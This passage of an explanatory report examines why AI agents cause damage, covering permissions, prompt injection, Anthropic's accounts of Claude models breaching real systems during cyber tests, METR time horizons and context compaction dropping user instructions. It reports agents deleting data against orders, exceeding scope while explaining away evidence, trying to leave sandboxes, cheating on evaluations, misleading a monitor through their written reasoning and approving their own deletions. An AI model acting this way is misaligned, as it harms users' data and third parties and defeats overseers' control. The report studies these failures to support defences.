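Whether a person can step in depends on how fast the agent acts. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a case in which Claude Code allegedly deleted about 466 files a second on average. Undistracted drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study typically needed nearly five seconds to take over, so a user who was watching closely might have stopped a nine-second job of many small steps about halfway through. But the PocketOS deletion was a single call. A 48-hour delay works better because it doesn't depend on how quickly anyone reacts. User approval also creates a pause, if the user reads the request.

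The remaining property is exposure to text from strangers. Agents read emails, web pages and customer notes, any of which may contain instructions aimed at the agent. Models don't reliably distinguish text they should work on from instructions they should follow, so a stranger may be able to direct an agent that has somebody else's access rights. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) found that stronger models tended to be easier to manipulate, because they are better at following complex instructions. The danger is greatest when an agent that reads strangers' text can also change or send things.

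Much of the evidence for this risk comes from researchers' demonstrations. Of the 199 incidents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, 89 were demonstrations and 72 caused real-world harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) also records the two separately, because a demonstration proves that an attack is feasible but not that it has harmed anyone.

Agents also do damage when no one is attacking them. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched public bug reports about coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures during everyday work. Of these, 170 involved lost data. More than 65% of all the failures arose while agents were fixing bugs or setting up systems. These figures don't show how often agents fail, because people rarely file a report when a task goes well.

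### A worked example of expected loss

A company can estimate what its agent's access is likely to cost. Let *p* be the chance that the agent wrongly deletes data in a given year, *D* the damage if nobody recovers any of it, and *u* the share that nobody can recover. The expected loss is

*L* = *p* × *D* × *u*

The following numbers are invented. A small company's live data is worth 200,000 dollars and its test data 2,000. Each year, the agent has a 10% chance of wrongly deleting data. The company would permanently lose 5% of the deleted data if it had backups that the agent couldn't reach, and half if it didn't.

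The 10% now applies to the test data, because separating the databases doesn't make the agent more careful. There is still a 0.5% chance that the agent damages live data, for example by using a stray token or proposing a harmful change that someone approves.

| Arrangement | Loss of live data | Loss of test data | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared database | 0.10 × 200,000 × 0.5 = 10,000 | Included | 10,000 dollars |
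| Shared database, protected backups | 0.10 × 200,000 × 0.05 = 1,000 | Included | 1,000 dollars |
| Separate databases | 0.005 × 200,000 × 0.5 = 500 | 0.10 × 2,000 × 0.5 = 100 | 600 dollars |
| Separate databases, protected backups | 0.005 × 200,000 × 0.05 = 50 | 0.10 × 2,000 × 0.05 = 10 | 60 dollars |

Together, the two measures reduce the expected loss by a factor of about 167 without improving the model. A company that instead halved *p* with a better model or clearer instructions, but kept its shared database, would still expect to lose 5,000 dollars a year.

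This holds only if the backups are out of the agent's reach. If one action can delete both the data and the backups, *u* is close to 1 exactly when the company needs it to be small. Kaya and colleagues found that in 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss under the databases' ordinary settings, the agents had destroyed protected records only in a backup copy that sat beside the original table. Many of those trials came from a task to remove everything except the tables named on a list that left out the backup.

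Proper backups did much better in a separate test that involved no AI model. Kaya and colleagues ran scripts of typical mistakes on four kinds of database, and between 15 and 18 of the mistakes on each caused permanent data loss. None did when the databases had the minimum backup described in their makers' documentation. However, the researchers took those backups just before the mistakes, and a real company would usually lose any changes made since its last backup.

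The formula also leaves out the harm caused by waiting for data to be recovered. Railway eventually recovered everything, so *u* was zero for PocketOS, but Crane spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

### The cost of narrow access

Every permission that a developer withholds from an agent also prevents some useful work. Replit's agent can no longer fix a damaged record in a live database, so the user has to switch on editing and repair the record by hand. People who chose Replit because they can't program may find that difficult.

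Kaya and colleagues measured some of the usefulness that agents lose when their access is restricted. They compared the databases' ordinary accounts with restricted ones, which they based mostly on the database makers' advice. On simple reading and editing tasks, the agents' success rate fell by at most nine percentage points with the restricted accounts. The restrictions also blocked changes to the structure of tables, even when the user had asked for them. On three of the databases, the models did so badly with full access that the test couldn't have detected a drop in success.

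The benefit varied widely between databases. On Valkey, restricted accounts cut the number of trials that permanently lost original records from 48 to none. This was because nearly all of those losses came from commands that empty a whole database, which the restricted account couldn't use. On PostgreSQL, the number stayed at 21, because the restricted account could still delete individual rows. When PostgreSQL refused to empty or drop a table, some agents deleted its rows instead. A developer could withhold that right too, but many apps need to delete rows in ordinary use.

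Granting rights for a shorter time has fewer drawbacks. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) applies the old security principle of least privilege to agents, so that authority is minimal, explicitly granted, and available only when the task needs it. The refund shop could, for instance, let its agent refund one particular order after the customer agrees, then withdraw that right once the refund goes through. Railway now offers a connection for agents with short-lived tokens and a choice of which projects the agent may manage.

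*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents left to judge how much access to use commonly chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have done the job. They did so more often after a temporary failure, when instructions in the prompt helped only a little. Extra training reduced this substantially without harming the models' general abilities, but a bad request is still possible.

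Many developers seem to accept whatever balance a product gives them. Crane took the broad token that Railway's process led him to, Lemkin assumed that his test and live databases were separate, and most of the AutoGen applications that Cihon and colleagues inspected ran on default settings. Companies that want to choose more carefully have little rigorous research to guide them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* rated none of the evidence as strong for isolating agents, defending them against hidden instructions or independently checking their work.

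## Reasoning: AI models that treated real computer systems as a simulation

Restricting an agent's permissions can prevent damage when its model reasons badly. If a barrier is missing by mistake, the model's reasoning may be the only protection left. This happened several times in security tests of Anthropic's Claude models.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth case in August, and in September examined the incidents in much more detail in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

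The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must retrieve a hidden piece of information (the "flag") from a target machine. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a configuration error in test environments that an outside partner had built. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products.

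### Four incidents in seven runs

| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How its reasoning described the outside systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and got into a security company's live database | Part of a simulated internet | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Got into one third party's system and downloaded files | A replica of the internet, with targets for other competitors | It recognised a real company and stopped |
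| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Downloaded a real company's user records and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Got into a third party's system and read one person's data | Machines belonging to the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |

Mythos 5's run lasted 1,881 actions. The model came across many signs that it was on the real internet and explained them away. After finding real web addresses, it wrote, "This is a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". The public repository removed the model's package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them, so the damage was probably smaller than it could have been.

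The internal research model, which is roughly as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target partway through because the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and decided that this internet was a complete replica. It then assumed that nearby machines were other competitors' targets.

Opus 4.7 found a company with almost the same name as the fictional one in its instructions. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise because it was reachable from inside the exercise. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target and tried to end the task, but the command for giving up didn't work. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run and looked for the flag elsewhere in between.

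Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity for similar cases and found no others as serious. But a model can cause this kind of harm without a configuration error. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of that exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic also notes OpenAI's disclosure in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

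### What reasoning does in the loop

An agent uses reasoning in several ways during its loop, and the refund agent in τ-bench needs all of them to help the customer with the water bottle. It has to split her goal into two calculations, one for the return and one for the exchange. It has to predict the effects of its actions, for example that registering the return will rule out an exchange on the same order. It has to read the result of each lookup and revise its plan if, say, the cheaper chair has sold out. It also has to decide when to stop and ask, which here means waiting for her "yes".

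The models in Anthropic's tests were good at some parts of reasoning. Mythos 5 followed a complicated plan for more than a thousand actions, but it misread the results and didn't stop when it should have.

Alternating written reasoning with actions goes back to *ReAct* (2022), by Yao, Zhao and colleagues. Researchers had already prompted language models to reason step by step without looking anything up, or to act without writing out their reasoning. *ReAct* combined the two by giving the model a few worked examples, each a sequence of thoughts, actions and results, and the model continued the pattern.

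One of the paper's questions is which device, apart from the Apple Remote, can control the program the remote was originally made for. A model that only reasoned answered "iPhone, iPad, and iPod Touch", which is wrong. The ReAct agent looked up the remote and learned that the program was called Front Row. Its search for "Front Row" failed, so it tried "Front Row (software)" and read that the keyboard's function keys also work. Writing a thought after each result gave the agent a chance to notice that a search had failed and change its plan.

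ReAct needed only examples in a prompt. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have also trained models to reason. They give a model problems with checkable answers, let it write long chains of reasoning, and reinforce the chains that lead to correct answers. Models trained this way break problems down, check their work and try another approach without an example to copy. In the incidents, they alternated between reasoning and tool calls for 10 to 34 hours without human involvement.

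Training that rewards a model for succeeding can also reward it for making excuses. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5's training, it found mild forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2 to 3% of episodes. In 42% of those, the model argued that it could ignore an instruction because the tests wouldn't check it. Anthropic doubts that its training directly encouraged the biased reasoning, because the overall rate did not rise during training, but it did not find a single root cause.

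### Biased reasoning and recklessness

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the configuration error. The models had repeatedly written that the internet was simulated, and Anthropic took these statements at face value. It then tested that explanation in several ways and withdrew it in September.

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run on its own and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged that 79% did. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised only three results, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because nobody asked the model the question during the run. Its reasoning still described the result as part of the simulation in 72% of cases.

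Anthropic also restarted the model from points in the record after editing what came just before. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger signs of a real system led it to write that the target might be real in about 88% of restarts, up from about 11%. It still went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of restarts. A line stating that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route, but in 22% of restarts it then looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

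Anthropic concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misaligned behaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic considers the incidents serious but not a new type of failure, because it had seen milder forms of both behaviours before.

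It found no attempts by the models to hide evidence of their actions or evade oversight, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. This is more reassuring about what the models did than about what they wrote. When Anthropic described a question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing after it had admitted some risk, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and insisted that everything was certainly simulated. Analysis of the model's internal activity gave weak evidence of unspoken doubts, which Anthropic treats as inconclusive.

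Biased reasoning can also mislead a supervisor when the agent isn't trying to hide anything. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, built on a Claude model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half. A company that reviews its agents by reading their explanations could be misled in the same way. Anthropic reported these findings about its own models, and it has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

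### Errors over a hundred steps

Long tasks are hard even for an agent that weighs evidence fairly. If each step has a 99% chance of going right, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. To complete 99% of such tasks, the agent would need to get about 99.99% of its steps right.

Like the earlier figure for 50 steps, these assume independent errors and no recovery. Real agents do recover. Suppose each step goes right with probability *p*, and the agent notices and repairs a share *s* of its errors before they matter. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability

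*P* = [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)]ⁿ

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time (*p*) and repairs 90% of its errors (*s*), it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. Repairing nine in ten errors helps as much as making a tenth as many. This is a large part of why checking results after each action is useful, provided the errors can be repaired.

The assumption of independence fails too, and the effect is harder to calculate. When errors cluster in a few runs, more of the other runs are free of them, so the simple formula can underestimate the average success rate. But the runs with errors can go very wrong. Once Mythos 5 had concluded that the internet was simulated, that mistake affected how it read one result after another. Looking for more evidence couldn't correct the mistake, because the model interpreted new evidence in light of its earlier conclusion.

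Anthropic observed this over the course of the run by pausing the record at many points and asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, up to about 88% of answers acknowledged that the actions might. Fewer than 200 actions later, about 15% did.

Instructions also had less effect after the model had taken several turns of its own. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope immediately before a harmful step, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of restarts. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the step, it stopped in 40%. A person who approves a plan at the start of a long task therefore can't assume that the model will follow the conditions of that approval as reliably an hour later.

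### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how long a task an agent can manage is the 50% time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the measurement works. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. The agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. It can be written as

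*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, so an experienced employee would often need less time.

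In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

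The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could plausibly raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

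Cheating also complicates the measurement. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with a ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts.

Even an exact 50% horizon would be a poor guide to how a model performs on work that has to be right 99% of the time. If a hypothetical model had a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a working week, and an 80% horizon of 8 hours, those two values would fix the curve, with *k* at about 0.86. If the curve holds that far out, the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person at most about 12 minutes.

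METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, and its reasons are also reasons to distrust the 12-minute figure. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could change the result considerably. As on τ-bench, there are also large differences between tasks that the average doesn't show. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

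An agent's failures matter less if they are caught before they take effect. A programmer can use an agent that succeeds half the time if tests expose the bad code and nobody installs it, but a shop can't use such an unreliable agent to handle refunds.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers a computer can check. Its November update added more open-ended tasks, on which models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

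Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, has tested models on the work its own employees do. In the October round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the requirements it would set for an employee. A score of 100% meant Epoch could hand the task to the model.

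The two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, caution that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements. The models' work on every task would have needed revision or been unacceptable if an employee had submitted it. Epoch had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

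Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability.

In the October results, models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement or for picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to work from, but Hong and colleagues found its graphic cluttered with too much information. An Epoch designer given the same task produced a clean, simple chart.

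Epoch is one small organisation with unusual work, and its own staff set the standard, which is higher than many companies would require. But the test includes skills that most benchmarks leave out, such as gathering context and deciding what matters, which an employer would need an agent to have.

### Skill, belief and permission

An agent's reasoning can fail because the agent lacks skill, is wrong about its situation, or misjudges what it is allowed to do. These failures can lead to actions that look alike, but they need different remedies.

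GPT-6 Astra showed a lack of skill in Epoch's October test. While running a pilot experiment on other models, it set their text limit too low, and 22% of runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as an important finding about the models, whereas a careful researcher would have suspected the settings. Better models will probably make fewer such mistakes, and in the meantime a knowledgeable reviewer can catch many of them.

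The internal research model's main problem was a wrong belief. Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had recognised a real company, and in some restarts added a sentence to its reasoning. The model backed off every time after a sentence stating that the situation was real, and never after one stating that the internet was simulated. With neither sentence, it backed off in only 5.5% of restarts, so its good decision in the original run may have been lucky. Plain, truthful labels can help an agent like this, such as a notice on every live system that real customers depend on it.

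Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, so further evidence made almost no difference. It touched the company's system in about 69% of unedited restarts and 67% of restarts where Anthropic had added a registration record for an established business. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and a forceful note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model was wrong about what it was permitted to do. It claimed authorisation in 75% of its initial answers to Anthropic, but conceded every time that its actions were not permitted when Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system.

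Mythos 5 fits more than one category. It was wrong about its situation, but its behaviour didn't change when that belief was corrected partway through, so Anthropic also considers it reckless. Greater skill wouldn't have helped and might have made the attack more effective.

The instructions could have said which systems were in scope, but none did. For example, a refund agent's instructions could name the orders it may change and require it to ask about any others. The effect of Anthropic's reminders faded, though, which is a reason to back up such a rule with narrow access rights.

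An agent also needs an acceptable way to fail. Anthropic changed the internal research model's instructions so that it could end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had discovered that its target was gone, the model gave up within four turns every time. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to give up, but its scaffold did not allow it to end the task.

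### How later Claude models behaved

Anthropic traces some of Mythos 5's behaviour to a choice it made during training. It trained one version of the model on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded it only for accepting failure. It trained another version without these tasks and penalised it for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it more usable and because training on the impossible tasks seemed to make the model lazy. It now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake.

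For its September assessment, Anthropic built simulated tasks that resembled the incidents. In one, the model could reach the flag only by going outside the permitted scope. In the other, which covered ordinary programming and data work, the model couldn't finish without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the flag exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
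|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they still took harmful actions in almost a third of the flag exercises. They did so only after writing, this time correctly, that the environment was simulated. The rates may overstate the danger in real use, both for this reason and because the test uses an automated examiner that tries to provoke bad behaviour.

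Anthropic also measured biased reasoning directly, by running each model five times through twelve simulated scenarios and having another model score the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. When Anthropic retrained Mythos 5 from midway through its training with a wider range of tasks that teach appropriate limits, its average fell to about 2.8. But Anthropic warns that as models become more capable, they may recognise a test and behave better only during it.

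## Memory: an email agent that lost its instruction to wait

An agent can reason well and still do the wrong thing if an instruction has dropped out of the text its model receives. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, believes this happened to her email agent in February 2026. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people install on their own computers and instruct by chat message.

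### Weeks on a toy inbox

Yue had used the agent for weeks on what she called her toy inbox, and it worked well enough that she trusted it and gave it access to her real one. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she told it to check this inbox too and suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to".

The agent started deleting emails. Yue's screenshots show it running one command after another, including one labelled "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", which spared only the messages on a keep list. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", but the commands continued. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. In a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she said the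 agent stopped only when she had killed all the processes there. The agent later reported that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. Fortune (2026) reported that Yue's post about it had close to 10 million views.

Her stop messages may have failed because of their wording. A reply on X, reproduced by PC Gamer, claimed that the single word "stop" would have aborted the run. OpenClaw's fixed code looks for messages that consist only of a known stop phrase, and Yue never sent "stop" by itself. Requiring exact wording makes an emergency control poorly suited to someone in a panic. The release notes for version 2026.2.24, published shortly afterwards, add "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list (OpenClaw, 2026), so two of her three orders should now work.

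### Was compaction the cause?

Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary, and that her instruction was lost in the process. Nobody has publicly confirmed this. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*, an anonymous review of the public sources, found no session logs, no full transcript and no report from OpenClaw's makers.

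Another user suggested that Yue had other instructions telling the agent to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she replied that before the incident she had deleted all the instructions of that kind she could find. She added that she might have missed something and hadn't figured that part out yet.

The agent's account seems to contradict Yue's. Landymore reports in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* that when Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction to wait, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it". But her question put the instruction back into the agent's context, so it could have given that answer whether or not a summary had dropped the instruction. Its answer is no better evidence than the Replit agent's claim that it had "panicked".

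An experiment shows her explanation is at least plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated inbox of 460 emails and asked an agent to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Its session reached the compaction limit before it could read the whole inbox. After the summary, a scripted user sent messages such as "Keep going" but never approved a deletion.

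Before compaction, the agent deleted no emails in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30. In one of these, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten emails. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary had dropped the instruction to wait, and in two of the 25 whose summary had kept it. The 30% is a rough estimate because the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued five times.

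### How a session outgrows the context window

Developers measure a context window in tokens, which in this sense are the words and parts of words that a model reads, and have nothing to do with the access token in the PocketOS case. A long session fills the window and overflows it roughly as follows:

1. The session begins with the agent's standing instructions, descriptions of its tools and the user's request.
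2. Every step adds the model's output, the tool call and the result. The results can be by far the largest part. In Wang and colleagues' inbox, a single call returned up to 25 complete emails.
3. The scaffold compares the total with a threshold. AWS's *Compaction* gives a default of 150,000 tokens for Claude models on Amazon's cloud service and a minimum of 50,000. Many scaffolds wait until the window is 90 to 95% full.
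4. When the total passes the threshold, a model writes a summary of the session.
5. The summary replaces the older text. OpenClaw also keeps the most recent messages word for word.

Once this has happened, the model no longer receives the discarded information, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out. The information may still be stored, though. *Compaction*, a page in the instructions for UK AISI's agent-testing software, notes that the agent keeps the whole history and only the model's input changes. That record helps people investigate afterwards, but an instruction in it has no effect on the model unless something puts it back into the model's input.

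Summaries are also very short. In Wang and colleagues' tests, histories of about 100,000 tokens became summaries that averaged roughly 350 to 860 tokens, depending on the model, the prompt and the material. Histories a tenth as long produced summaries nearly the same size, so the summary of a longer session keeps a smaller share of the material.

What the summary keeps depends largely on its purpose. In its default prompt, Anthropic asks the model to write down anything that would help it make progress on the task, including the state, next steps and learnings. An agent sorting emails needs a record of which ones it has read and what to do next. It can keep sorting without the instruction to wait, so a summary that omits that instruction can look complete.

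### Forty emails and a thousand

Suppose that an agent's standing instructions and tool descriptions take up *F* tokens, each email adds *e* tokens (including the agent's comments on it), and compaction starts at *T* tokens. The agent reaches its first compaction after

*n* = (*T* − *F*) / *e*

emails. With invented values of 10,000 for *F*, 400 for *e* and 150,000 for *T*, *n* is 350.

A test inbox of 40 emails then needs 26,000 tokens in total, about a sixth of the threshold for summarising. If the owner starts a new session for each test, the agent will never summarise anything, however many times the test is repeated. The tests would therefore show only that the agent obeys the instruction to wait while it can see that instruction.

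The same agent would need 410,000 tokens for an inbox of 1,000 emails. It reaches the compaction threshold after 350. If the context restarts at 12,000 tokens, including a 2,000-token summary, the next compaction comes 345 emails later. The agent therefore handles the last 650 emails without the owner's original message, and for the last 305 it works from a summary based partly on an earlier summary.

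A tester can make the failure easier to reproduce by lowering the compaction threshold, but in this example even the 50,000-token minimum on Amazon's service would allow 100 emails before the first compaction. The tester also needs a larger test inbox, or has to force a summary halfway through and check what the agent does next.

### Four kinds of memory

Yue's instruction could be lost because, as far as anyone knows, it existed only in the conversation, which is the agent's working memory. Sumers and colleagues distinguish working memory from three kinds of long-term memory, and OpenClaw has something like all four. The file names in the table come from codepointer, in *[OpenClaw] 8 Ways to Stop Agents from Losing Context*.

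| Memory | What it holds | Example in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Working | What the model can take into account at this step | The user's request and the emails it has just read |
| Episodic | Past events | A notes file for each date |
| Semantic | Facts | `USER.md`, a file of the user's preferences |
| Procedural | How to behave and carry out tasks | Standing instructions such as "be proactive", the program's code, and the model itself |

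The last three survive the end of a session, but a person or program has to write the notes first. When an OpenClaw session approaches compaction, the scaffold gives the agent an extra turn, hidden from the user, to save whatever it thinks matters while the full history is still available. This protects an instruction only if the model recognises that the instruction will still matter, and the same judgement can go wrong when the history is summarised.

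Retrieval can fail as well. OpenClaw loads some files automatically at the start of a session. It shortens long ones by keeping mostly the beginning and some of the end, so it can drop a rule in the middle. Other agents search their notes and retrieve only those that seem relevant. If the user asks such an agent to "tidy" the inbox, the search might miss a note about never deleting emails.

Notes also need updating. If a user changes their mind and the agent adds a new note without removing the old one, later sessions load both. Yue was trying to do this kind of maintenance when she searched for "be proactive" instructions, but she couldn't be sure she had found them all. A false memory, or one an attacker has planted, can persist in the same way and influence every later session that retrieves it.

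Stored experience changes what agents do. In *Reflexion* (2023), Shinn and colleagues had an agent write a short reflection after each failed attempt and read it before the next one. After repeated attempts, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks in a simulated household. But in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), Xiong, Lin and colleagues found that when a new task resembled a stored one, agents tended to produce much the same output as before, so mistakes in the stored record carried over into later work.

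### What summaries drop

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that losing a rule leads agents to break it. Chen gave agents built on seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. The agents did harmless work until the scaffold compacted the session. Then the user asked for the forbidden action. A program checked each agent's final tool call, so the result didn't depend on grading by another model.

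With the full history in view, no agent broke its rule. After compaction, agents broke it in 30% of episodes, and the two worst models did so in 59%. All the violations came in the 315 episodes where the summary had dropped the rule, 38% of which had one. There were none in the 90 episodes where the summary had kept it. Chen also edited summaries by hand for one model, GLM-5.1, which broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out and never when Chen put it back.

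The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A company that uses a different model for summaries to save money could make a careful agent less safe. When Chen cut the limit for summaries from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

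Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules particular to one organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only six points for rules against things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Yue's instruction resembles a spending limit, because deleting old newsletters is normally helpful and was wrong here only because of what she had told the agent.

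Chen's short summaries were a deliberately harsh test, and estimates of how often rules get lost vary widely. Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different instructions into long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions, and found that the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. Most of the models that wrote the summaries were small enough for researchers to run themselves, and many of the histories were separate conversations joined together, so the instruction often had little to do with the text around it. But when they tested real coding sessions that already contained 126 instructions, no method kept more than 28.6%.

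An instruction's position also affected whether summaries kept it. In one set of tests, they kept 36% of instructions from the beginning of the history, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. People usually state their conditions when they assign a task, as Yue did, so the conditions tend to come near the beginning, where summaries kept the fewest instructions. Marking an instruction as important helped, but most marked instructions were still lost.

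More capable models lose fewer instructions during compaction, but they still lose many. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints. Each new summary drew on the last one, and nothing restored a lost rule. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model.

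Salle and colleagues also studied 44 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of these. They lost 6% of the descriptions of what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a lost description of what to build by reading its own half-finished code, but that code won't contain an instruction such as "don't touch the login page".

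This pattern makes the problem easy to overlook for a developer who checks only whether the agent finishes its work. When Salle and colleagues made compaction more frequent, scores on long tasks hardly changed for the two models with the largest context windows that compacted regularly. They did not find that lost rules caused cheating in their tests, because the agents that cheated had begun cheating before the first compaction. The evidence for that link comes from Chen's experiment and the simulated inbox.

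Instructions can also become less effective while they are still in the text, as Anthropic's reminders to Mythos 5 did. Chen cites Gamage (2026), who found that agents become less likely to obey prohibitions as a conversation gets longer.

### Repeating, protecting or enforcing an instruction

The simplest remedy is to state the rule again. When Wang and colleagues added the rule to the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13 out of 100. In one of the 13, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

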